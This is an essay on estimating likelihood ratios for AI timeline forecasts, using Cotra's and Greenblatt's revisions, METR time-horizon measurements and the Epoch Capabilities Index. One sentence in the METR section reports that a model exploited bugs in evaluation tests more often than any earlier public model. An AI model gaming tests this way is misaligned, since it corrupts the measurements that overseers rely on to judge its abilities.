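Raising a 5% prior to even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 19. To find out whether the evidence about AI is anywhere near that strong, a forecaster needs a way to estimate the ratio. They can judge directly how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, or work backwards from how far someone's forecast moved. (Ratios can also come from conditional forecasts, in which people say in advance what they would believe if some event happened.)

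### Estimating the ratio directly

In the direct method, a forecaster describes an observation, estimates its probability if the claim is true and if the claim is false, and divides the first by the second. Suppose the claim is that transformative AI will arrive by 2036, and the observation is that within a year AI systems can complete most software projects that take a person a month. The forecaster gives this a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Seeing it would give a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, which is about 0.6 bits of evidence for the claim. Not seeing it would give a ratio of 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, which is a stronger two bits against.

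It is best to write these numbers down before the year starts, because afterwards a sceptic can easily decide that the result was always coming, and an enthusiast can decide that nobody thought it possible. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made this kind of commitment in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He was responding to an Anthropic document that seemed to claim one of the company's models had made its staff four times as productive. He calls this very unlikely and guesses that the true figure is about 1.55 times. But if he became convinced of the fourfold gain, his median for an automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. He expected some people at Anthropic to lengthen their timelines if the gain proved much smaller than they thought.

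He also had to define "four times as productive". He took it to mean that staff would be indifferent between having the AI and having every hour of their work, including meetings, count as four. Finishing last week's tasks four times faster would be a much weaker result, because people also use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise skip. A likelihood ratio estimated for one of these results doesn't apply to the other.

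A change in a median doesn't give a likelihood ratio, but made-up probabilities can illustrate how strongly a confirmed fourfold gain would count as evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. They give a confirmed fourfold gain a 12% chance if that is true and a 2% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 6, so confirmation would raise the 30% to 72%. Without confirmation, the 30% would fall to about 28%. Evidence can therefore be strong even when it is improbable under both hypotheses.

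### The ceiling on a likelihood ratio

No probability exceeds 1, so the top of the fraction can't either. This puts a ceiling on the ratio:

P(E | H) / P(E | not H) ≤ 1 / P(E | not H)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The first probability can't exceed 1, so the second sets a ceiling on the ratio. MacAskill's limit of 100 on the evidence that we live at the hinge of history is an example, with a second probability of 0.01. The evidence reaches the ceiling only if the first probability is 1.

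| Probability of the evidence if the claim is false | Highest possible ratio | Highest posterior from a 5% prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 9.5% |
| 20% | 5 | 21% |
| 5% | 20 | 51% |
| 1% | 100 | 84% |

A result that sceptics also expected is therefore weak evidence, however impressive it looks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how many people who weren't worried about AI become much more worried after trying a new model such as GPT-4. He thinks this can make sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon. Someone who had expected the improvement has already included it in their forecast.

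The reply "we expected that too" only helps the sceptic if it is true. The denominator of the likelihood ratio is the probability a sceptical view gave to the result beforehand, and people are bad at remembering what they would have said. A sceptic who would have given a result a 10% chance can't treat it as unremarkable once it happens, because its likelihood ratio could be as high as 10. Recorded forecasts help because they were made before the result was known, which is also why the direct method works best in advance.

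### Imagining each hypothesis

All of this assumes that a forecaster can say how probable the evidence would be if a claim they reject were true. This is much harder for rival views of AI than for textbook problems about coins and medical tests, where we know what a world with a biased coin looks like. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, a forum essay, argues that a forecaster must understand each hypothesis well enough to assume it is true and work out what else would follow. It compares this to a murder mystery. A detective who can't see how a suspect could have committed the murder can't say how probable the clues are if that suspect did it.

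The essay suggests that anyone who wants to compare other people's theories of AI should be able to state each one so well that its supporters would take them for a fellow supporter. It adds that many people can't do this, including some who invented the competing theories.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described a failure of this kind in herself in 2022. She spent most of her time picturing concrete worlds in which AI progressed quickly and hardly any picturing worlds in which it progressed slowly. A forecaster in this position will probably underestimate how often slow worlds produce impressive AI, which makes the denominator of the likelihood ratio too small and the ratio too large. Conversely, sceptics who have never pictured in detail how transformative AI might arrive by 2036 may not notice events that such an arrival would require.

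### Working backwards from a revision

Most forecasters never write down how probable the evidence was under each hypothesis, but many publish a probability and later revise it. Dividing the odds after the revision by the odds before it gives the implied likelihood ratio, as with the two forecasters who started at 5%.

Cotra did this calculation for her own forecast. In 2020 she published a draft report that forecast transformative AI from estimates of how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036 at the time, and 35% two years later. The odds rose from 0.18 to 0.54, a ratio of about 3. Her probability for 2050 rose from 50% to 60% over the same period, a ratio of 1.5. Measured in bits, the same considerations moved her forecast for 2050 a little over a third as far as her forecast for 2036.

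She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance. The first was that she had lowered the bar for a transformative system. She used to think it would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, but now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon deliver the rest. She had also decided that such a system might not need to learn new skills efficiently, a requirement that had made training look expensive. Next came changes to her model, including a more realistic treatment of how investment speeds up research. News about AI came near the bottom of the list. Bigger models had kept getting better, and progress on some standard tests had been faster than forecasters predicted. Last, she corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by nearly a factor of ten. Against these reasons, she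 was surprised to see so few commercial uses of language models.

Greenblatt has twice revised his probability that AI will be able to fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028, in opposite directions. At the start of 2025 he put it at about 25%. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer, he cut it to about 15%, as he explained in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). That cut implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53.

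Progress in 2025 was faster than usual. The time horizons METR measured doubled about every 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024. But Greenblatt had thought there was a decent chance of much faster progress, perhaps 8-hour tasks by the middle of the year, and companies did much larger training runs without any big jump. The same year could have raised the forecast of someone who had expected a slowdown. Greenblatt took it as evidence that fairly fast progress would last longer, but the other evidence outweighed this even for the start of 2033, where his probability fell from 50% to 45%.

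In early 2026 he raised the forecast for the end of 2028 again, from around 15% to "a bit below 30%". If we take this to mean 29%, the ratio is 2.3. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives his reasons. Two successive rounds of new models had beaten his expectations. He had seen AI systems complete software tasks that would take a person months or years, as long as the results were cheap and easy to check. He also thought that better software for directing the models would make them considerably more useful. Another reason was itself a forecast, that companies would train with much more computing power in 2026. But he found that the models still had poor judgment, which was improving more slowly than their other skills, and that they did "a lot of stupid stuff" when he used them to automate research projects.

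| Forecaster and year | Claim | Revision | Implied ratio | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI by 2036 | 15% to 35% | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI by 2050 | 50% to 60% | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | 25% to 15% | 0.53 | −0.9 |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | 15% to 29% | 2.3 | 1.2 |

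These ratios are small. On Jeffreys's scale, both upward revisions of near-term forecasts are not worth more than a bare mention, although Cotra's ratio of 3.05 is just below the unrounded threshold of about 3.16 for the next grade. Greenblatt's two ratios, 0.53 and 2.3, multiply to about 1.2, so the evidence he saw between the start of 2025 and the spring of 2026 left his forecast close to where it began.

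Other people drew different conclusions from the software demonstrations. One reader argued that the tasks look long but split easily into small pieces, so a large team could finish them even if nobody worked for more than a few days or knew much about the whole project. Greenblatt thought this might well be right, but replied that AI limited to such pieces could still speed up AI research a lot. Another reader took the demonstrations as evidence against an early takeoff in AI research. This reader reasoned that if systems can complete very hard tasks and still lack good research judgment, they probably succeed by combining a huge number of shallow tricks, and AI research needs something else. This argument implies a likelihood ratio below 1, and it relies on a definite idea of what a slow world would look like.

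### What an implied ratio leaves out

Forecasters usually round their numbers. If Cotra's 15% could mean anything from 12.5% to 17.5%, and her 35% anything from 32.5% to 37.5%, the implied ratio could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.2. Rounding matters even more for small probabilities. Someone who rounds to the nearest percentage point and moves from 1% to 2% might have seen evidence with a ratio of 5 or no evidence at all.

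The numbers can also be unstable before anyone rounds them. Readers pointed out that Cotra's new forecast put 10% on transformative AI by 2026, only another 5% on the next four years and another 20% on the six after that, which is a strange distribution. Greenblatt says his guesses are "pretty reflectively unstable" and that he moved moderately towards longer timelines in the last week before publishing, just by thinking more.

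Changes of definition are harder to spot. In a footnote, Greenblatt explains that his 30% is for "parity" in AI research, where losing the AI would hurt more than losing the researchers. He gives perhaps 26% for full automation, where firing all the researchers would slow the work by only about 5%. His earlier 15% was also for full automation, so the odds ratio is 2.0, and his two revisions cancel almost exactly. Comparing the 15% with the 30% would give 2.4, but nearly a quarter of the bits would come from the switch to an easier milestone.

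Finally, an implied ratio includes everything that changed the forecaster's mind. Cotra said her factor of 3 covered both what she had observed and what she had concluded from further thought, and most of the reasons she listed came from further thought. If the news about AI accounted for half of the update in bits, its ratio would be only about 1.7, and the order of her list suggests that it accounted for less than half. Someone who already accepted her new arguments in 2020 should have updated much less than she did over the next two years.

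Finding a tenfold error in the price of computation is a good reason to change a forecast, but other forecasters shouldn't count it as something that happened in the world between 2020 and 2022. Cotra also suspected that social pressures affected her numbers. She had a reason to move too little, because a large revision would make her earlier view look foolish, and a reason to move too far, because most of her friends and colleagues already believed in short timelines. The backward method can't separate the corrected error or the social pressures from the evidence.

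### Strong evidence and weak evidence

Ratios of 2 or 3 are tiny compared with some from daily life. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Mark Xu describes telling someone his name. The odds that a random person is called Mark Xu are, generously, 1 to a million. After hearing the name, the other person would probably have bet at 20 to 1 that it was on his driving licence. The implied ratio is 20 million, or about 24 bits. Xu thinks people who work through Bayes' rule explicitly may be too reluctant to accept ratios this large.

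The ceiling explains where the 24 bits come from. People who aren't called Mark Xu almost never say they are, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is tiny. Gregory Lewis doubted that people can judge ratios above 100, but he made an exception for things they observe directly, and hearing a name is close to direct observation.

In a parody of Xu's post, someone asks the writer whether he is evil, and he says no. The prior odds that a person is evil are perhaps 1 to 10, and this answer barely changes them, because evil people would say no as well. The likelihood ratio is less than 2, or under one bit of evidence. The parody argues, without disputing Xu's example, that evidence is often strong when the source is mostly honest and the question has thousands of possible answers, and often weak when the source may be lying or mistaken, especially on yes-or-no questions.

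Commenters on Xu's post raised a further limit. If one person in a thousand carries a perfect forgery of someone else's licence, looking at licences can never make you more than 99.9% sure of anyone's name. The same applies to AI tests. If there is a one in ten chance that a test is flawed in a way that would let any current system do well on it, a high score has a probability of at least 0.1 even if the claim is false. Its likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 10.

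Very little evidence about timelines is as strong as someone telling you their name. A company executive's statement that AGI is close is more like an answer to "are you evil?", since a company that is raising money has reasons to say so whether or not it is true. A test score is more like putting your hand out of the window and finding it wet, an example from the discussion of the parody. The wet hand is very strong evidence that it is raining outside your window, but weaker evidence that it is raining across town. Similarly, a verified score is almost conclusive evidence that a system can pass that test, but much weaker evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, because the system could also pass if transformative AI were decades away.

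Strong evidence about the arrival date is also hard to find because the nearest alternatives are so similar. Hearing "Mark Xu" rules out "Mark Wu" almost as firmly as it rules out "Jane Smith", but no observation available today could separate arrival in 2030 from arrival in 2032 that firmly. Evidence about as strong as a stated name would have to come from a late step on the way to transformative AI, such as an AI company dismissing all its researchers and still improving its models at the same speed. A confirmed fourfold gain in productivity would be an earlier, weaker sign of the same kind. Forecasters need far fewer than 24 bits, though. Moving from a 5% prior to even odds takes only 4.2 bits, so several moderate pieces of evidence could be enough if they were independent.

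### Evidence that shares a cause

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), a paper on forecasting with AI systems, derives the condition for multiplying ratios: the pieces of evidence must be independent given the outcome. In other words, once we assume the claim is true, learning one piece must tell us nothing more about the other, and the same must hold once we assume it is false. If this condition fails, the second ratio has to take the first piece of evidence into account:

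ratio for both = P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | E₁, H) / P(E₂ | E₁, not H)

Suppose a new model sets records on two benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Each record has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, for a likelihood ratio of 2. If the records were independent, their combined ratio would be 4, which would raise a 5% prior to 17%. But a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the other. Suppose that, given the first record, the second has a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. The second record then multiplies the ratio by only 1.06, so the combined ratio is 2.1 and the 5% prior rises to 10%.

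The error grows quickly with the number of records. Ten independent records with a ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 1,024 and raise a forecaster's probability from 5% to 98%. If each record after the first multiplies the ratio by only 1.06, the combined ratio is about 3.3 and the probability rises to 15%.

A second benchmark provides much more evidence when its result disagrees with the first. If the model has set the first record, the probability that it fails to set the second is 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.10 if it is false. A failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which completely cancels the evidence from the first record. This makes the second test worth running, even though it will usually add almost nothing.

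*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* warns that people remember a series of small updates that all seemed to favour the same view, and don't realise that each was the same update again. In its example, GPT-4 may have been a real surprise to someone whose theory predicted that language models wouldn't get that far, or that companies wouldn't be able to control their behaviour so well with human feedback. Researchers then found several other ways to adjust the behaviour of such models. Those later papers shouldn't count as further evidence against the theory, because once the first method had worked, almost any theory would have predicted that others would work too. The essay adds that if multiplying your likelihood ratios gives a huge number, but nothing surprised you along the way, the ratios are probably wrong.

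Greenblatt handled one case of this well in his 2026 revision. A model from late 2025 had beaten his expectations, which he says wasn't much of an update by itself. He raised his expectations, the next model beat those too, and he updated further. He judged the second model against what he expected after seeing the first, as the formula requires. He also warns against counting faster progress twice, since his timelines already assumed that AI research would speed up as AI became more useful for it.

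Forecasting systems built on language models have the same problem. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a method in which a language model estimates a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. It notes that simply multiplying these ratios overcounts dependent evidence. One version of the method gives the model a summary of the earlier evidence without the current probability, so that the current forecast doesn't influence the new estimate. A human forecaster could do the same by estimating the ratio before looking at their last published forecast.

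### The case against single numbers

Some people think a forecaster who knows this little shouldn't give a single probability. One alternative is an imprecise probability, which is a range, or more generally a set, of probabilities that the forecaster considers reasonable. The forecaster applies Bayes' rule to every member of the set. For example, if the prior is between 1% and 10% and the likelihood ratio is between 1.5 and 4, the posterior is between 1.5% and 31%. This represents the forecaster's uncertainty more accurately than a single figure, but it may not be much help to someone who has to make a decision. The method also fails for a forecaster who starts with every probability between 0 and 1, because no finite amount of evidence will narrow that range.

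Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a different approach, based on a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. Lohn, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, writes about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but the method would apply equally to arrival dates. In his example, we have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so our "belief" that the next roll will be a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. One of the three sides we have seen has a star, so a reasonable probability is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility represents our ignorance about the three sides we haven't seen.

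Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is then the evidence for it as a share of all the evidence, leaving out ignorance. So an expert who says 25% might have a lot of evidence, a quarter of it for catastrophe, or might assign 0.1% to evidence for, 0.3% to evidence against and 99.6% to ignorance. Lohn shows that two groups who put the probability at 0.1% and 25% could agree exactly on the evidence for catastrophe and differ only on how strong the evidence against it is and how much they don't know.

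Problems arise when we combine experts' beliefs. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the rest of their confidence is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, the combined belief is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn accepts that it is an important shortcoming to have several rules that give different and sometimes paradoxical results. He also notes that both rules assume independent experts. For experts who have read the same articles, he recommends a method closer to averaging, which would give about 17% here if we treat their figures as ordinary probabilities and weight them equally.

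A Bayesian would object that the 4.2% assumes a prior, which Lohn says in a footnote is in effect 50%. From that starting point, the experts' estimates of 15% and 20% both reflect evidence against a catastrophe, so combining them lowers the probability. But suppose both experts had started from 4%, which is close to Davidson's calendar-year estimate for AGI by 2036. Then the same estimates would reflect evidence *in favour*, with likelihood ratios of about 4.2 and 6, and the combined probability would be 51% if that evidence was independent. An analyst who combines forecasts of transformative AI without checking the forecasters' priors could be wrong by a factor of ten.

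A Bayesian can also represent ignorance by how easily a probability would move. In Davidson's method, for example, one more failure lowers a 25% chance to 20% if it rests on a single virtual success, but only to 24.9% if it rests on 100. So a forecaster who gives a single number can show how little is behind it by saying how far a given piece of evidence would shift it. Lohn thinks full probability distributions usually impose more structure than anyone can justify, which is a fair complaint about many published timelines.

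Greenblatt defends precise numbers even though he admits that his own are unstable. He thinks rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% would make his forecasts slightly worse, and he sees no contradiction in expecting to change a number by more than that after further thought. Lohn still wants policymakers to ask for probabilities, but he also wants them to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

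## Measurements of what AI systems can do

Forecasters who expect transformative AI soon often point to how fast AI systems are improving on tests. Long trends are hard to draw from ordinary benchmarks, because models soon score close to the maximum and the harder test that replaces the old one has a different scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizons, which avoid this problem by rating every task by how long it takes a skilled person.

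### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it usually uses an estimate. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

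The next step is to fit a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has an even chance of success. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β about 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

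A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chance on a particular task of that length can be much higher or lower. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

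### Results and doubling times

The first five rows of this table come from METR's January 2026 update. The last row includes a correction that METR made in March.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
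| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Across all models since 2019, the horizon doubled every 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. It doubled every 131 days across models since 2023 and every 89 days across those since 2024. Part of this speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. METR's older task suite gave doubling times of 165 and 109 days for the same two periods. Switching to the new suite lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

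*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates recent growth at tenfold a year and says this suggests a median of three years to AGI. But it predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies have recently expanded reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't keep expanding it at the same rate once it uses a sizeable share of their computing power.

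### The March correction and the ceiling of the suite

Until March 2026, METR's fitting method penalised steep curves, which made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. According to a METR post from that month, fixing this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The post also shows that better performance on short tasks can lower a model's measured horizon when that horizon is near the edge of the suite. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very short tasks, which flattens its curve and extends it to longer tasks. If it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its measured horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9.

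Most of the other reasonable changes METR tried also lowered the figure. METR's estimates of task length are noisy, and about 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are therefore probably shorter than estimated, and correcting for this might cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. But METR thinks the main source of uncertainty is which tasks are in the suite. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR has human completion times for only five of those.

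In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The following month METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model had exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) based its capability testing on five difficult tasks.

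METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

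### Four months or seven?

We can use two rows of the January table to test whether the horizon doubles every four months (the fast trend) or every seven (the slow trend). Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months later with 320 minutes. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 5.3, or 2.42 doublings. Over nine months, we would expect 2.25 doublings (9/4) on the fast trend and 1.29 (9/7) on the slow trend.

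To get a likelihood ratio, we also need to know how far a measurement is likely to stray from the true trend. Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings. Write d for the observed number of doublings, and f and s for the numbers that the fast and slow trends predict. Then

likelihood ratio = exp( ((d − s)² − (d − f)²) / (2 × 0.6²) )

The observation is 1.13 doublings away from the slow trend's prediction and 0.17 away from the fast trend's, so the likelihood ratio is about 5.7 in favour of the fast trend.

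The error of 0.6 doublings is illustrative, but METR's intervals suggest a similar figure, about 0.7 if the errors in the two measurements are independent and somewhat less if they partly cancel because both models did the same tasks. The ratio is 5.7 with an error of 0.6, 3.6 with an error of 0.7, and 49 with an error of 0.4. If the March correction cut Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left the older model's unchanged, the 5.7 would fall to 2.4.

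If we start instead with OpenAI's o3, which came out on 16 April 2025 with a horizon of 121 minutes, the horizon doubled 1.40 times in the 7.3 months before Opus 4.5. The fast trend predicts 1.82 doublings and the slow trend 1.04. The observed number is slightly closer to the slow trend, and the ratio is about 0.94.

Moving the starting point by seven weeks therefore removes all the evidence for the fast trend. Over such short periods, the two predictions differ by less than one doubling, which is not much more than the measurement error, so a single high or low measurement can decide the result. Later progress looks slow if the starting model was unusually good and fast if it was weak. A forecaster who can choose which two models to compare can therefore determine the result, perhaps without noticing. The two ratios also can't be multiplied, because both depend on the same measurement of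 Opus 4.5.

Longer periods separate the two trends much better. After 18 months the two predictions would be 1.9 doublings apart, and a result exactly on the fast trend would have a likelihood ratio of about 175. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another forum post, likewise argues that the chart's trend is clear over several years but too noisy to separate models released close together.

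A later model doesn't necessarily give stronger evidence. If we go from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the likelihood ratio rises above 90 with an error of 0.6 doublings, but it is only about 5 with an error of about one doubling. The larger error is more realistic because the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide.

Fitting a line to all the models avoids having to choose two to compare. For models since 2023, the new suite gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time, which includes four months and excludes seven. The old suite's interval was 129 to 211 days, which narrowly excludes both. Four months describes recent years better than seven, but how strongly the evidence supports it depends on which tasks METR used.

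### From the trend to a date

A forecaster still has to turn a doubling time into a probability of transformative AI. Suppose the probability of transformative AI by 2030 is 40% if the fast trend is right and 10% if the slow one is, and the forecaster initially considers the two trends equally likely. The forecaster then starts with a 25% probability of transformative AI by 2030.

A likelihood ratio of 5.7 raises the probability of the fast trend from 50% to 85%. The probability of transformative AI is then 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.1, or 35.5%. Its odds rise from 0.33 to 0.55, so the likelihood ratio for the date claim is only about 1.65.

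| Likelihood ratio for the fast trend | Probability of transformative AI by 2030 | Likelihood ratio for that date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.94 | 24.5% | 0.98 |
| 5.7 | 35.5% | 1.65 |
| 49 | 39.4% | 1.95 |
| Conclusive proof | 40% | 2 |

Under these assumptions, the ratio for the date can't exceed 2, however good the measurements become. Even on the fast trend, there is a 60% chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2030. A better measurement of the doubling time wouldn't show whether the ability to complete long software tasks would lead to an economic transformation, or how soon.

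A more sceptical forecaster who starts at 5% might use 0.08 and 0.02 instead of 0.4 and 0.1. The same evidence would then raise the 5% to about 7%. Someone who ends a year of fast progress at 7% may therefore accept METR's measurements completely. To get from 5% to 40%, a forecaster needs other evidence, or a much stronger belief that the fast trend leads to transformative AI and the slow trend doesn't. (The forecasting models that extrapolate these trends try to supply the missing link.)

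### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of 40 benchmarks across many domains into a single score. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin calls it the measure of progress he cares about most. He reports that it rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024 and two to three times faster from September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models arrived. Other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration.

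Throughout this period, people predicted that AI progress was about to stall, and the steady rise of the index is strong evidence against them. It is much weaker evidence for transformative AI by 2030, because most people who expect it later also expected AI to keep improving. For example, suppose continued growth has a probability of 0.95 if transformative AI arrives by 2030. If it doesn't, suppose there is a 30% chance of a barrier to progress, in which case continued growth has a probability of 0.1, and a 70% chance of steady progress, in which case it has a probability of 0.9. Continued growth then has an overall probability of 0.66 if transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2030, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.4.

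The index also overlaps with METR's measurements. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If one measure predicts the other this well, a forecaster who has already updated on time horizons should update only slightly on the index.

Acceleration would be more informative, since fewer people expected it. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos Preview brought about six months' progress in three months in spring 2026. Wiblin noted in July that progress then returned to the old rate for two months, although Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. He thought the jump might have come from training an unusually large model earlier than expected, and said it would be a big deal if progress sped up again with the next release.

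METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published a report on 5 November. It found that the company's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for this estimate and notes that the test scores included three internal models better than any the public had seen.

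Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Suppose one camp expected a speed-up of 2 times and the other 1.2 times. If we treat METR's range as a 95% interval, a measurement of 2 favours the first camp by a likelihood ratio of about 18. With the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 assumed earlier, the same measurement favours transformative AI by 2030 by a ratio of only about 1.9, because under those assumptions this ratio cannot exceed 2.

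The ratio of 18 also depends on how we draw the trend line. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate matched the data quite well. If the lasting speed-up is 1.63 and the error stays the same, the ratio falls to about 1.8. Zvi replies that a jump alone was a reasonable reading of the public models, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. Both views are compatible with some real acceleration.

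Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's other reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, so its own index could accelerate more than the best score in the industry.

### Saturated benchmarks

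A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. AI systems improved far faster than many people thought possible on benchmarks such as FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles, which test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules.

How much the quick saturation of these two benchmarks should move a forecaster depends on which sceptical view they are comparing it with. Suppose quick saturation has a probability of 0.8 if transformative AI arrives by 2030. Sceptics who thought that language models could only recombine their training data and would get stuck on problems that require new ideas might have given it a probability of 0.1, which makes the likelihood ratio 8. Sceptics who expect AI to improve quickly wherever a program can check the answer, but to struggle elsewhere, might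 have given it 0.6, which makes the ratio 1.3. The result therefore counts much more strongly against the first view than against the second. The two benchmarks also aren't independent evidence, because the same general improvements in reasoning raised both scores.

GDPval, OpenAI's test of well-defined computer tasks from 44 professions, is harder for the second group to dismiss because most of its tasks are outside mathematics and programming. Wiblin reports that the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time when the test came out in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. However, people graded the original answers and AI systems graded the later ones, and the tasks are much tidier than a whole job.

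### The sceptical case

The main objection to these measurements is that they cover the kind of work AI does best. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that can check the result. Developers can use such checks to train models, and they have worked harder on programming than on any other skill because it is lucrative and helps with AI research. Rapid progress on METR's tasks may therefore be a poor guide to progress on work that programs can't check. Wiblin also points out that programming is only part of AI research, and that it takes up less of researchers' time as AI does more of it.

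Measuring at 50% success also makes the numbers look bigger. A company couldn't replace its staff with a system that never completes a third of the tasks. The people METR times are also new to each project, and Wiblin thinks someone who knew the software well might in some cases finish in as little as a tenth of the time.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the sample of human testers is tiny and biased. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, thinks the time humans take on a task is the wrong measure of its difficulty. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in the original suite. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company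 could train for them, even by accident.

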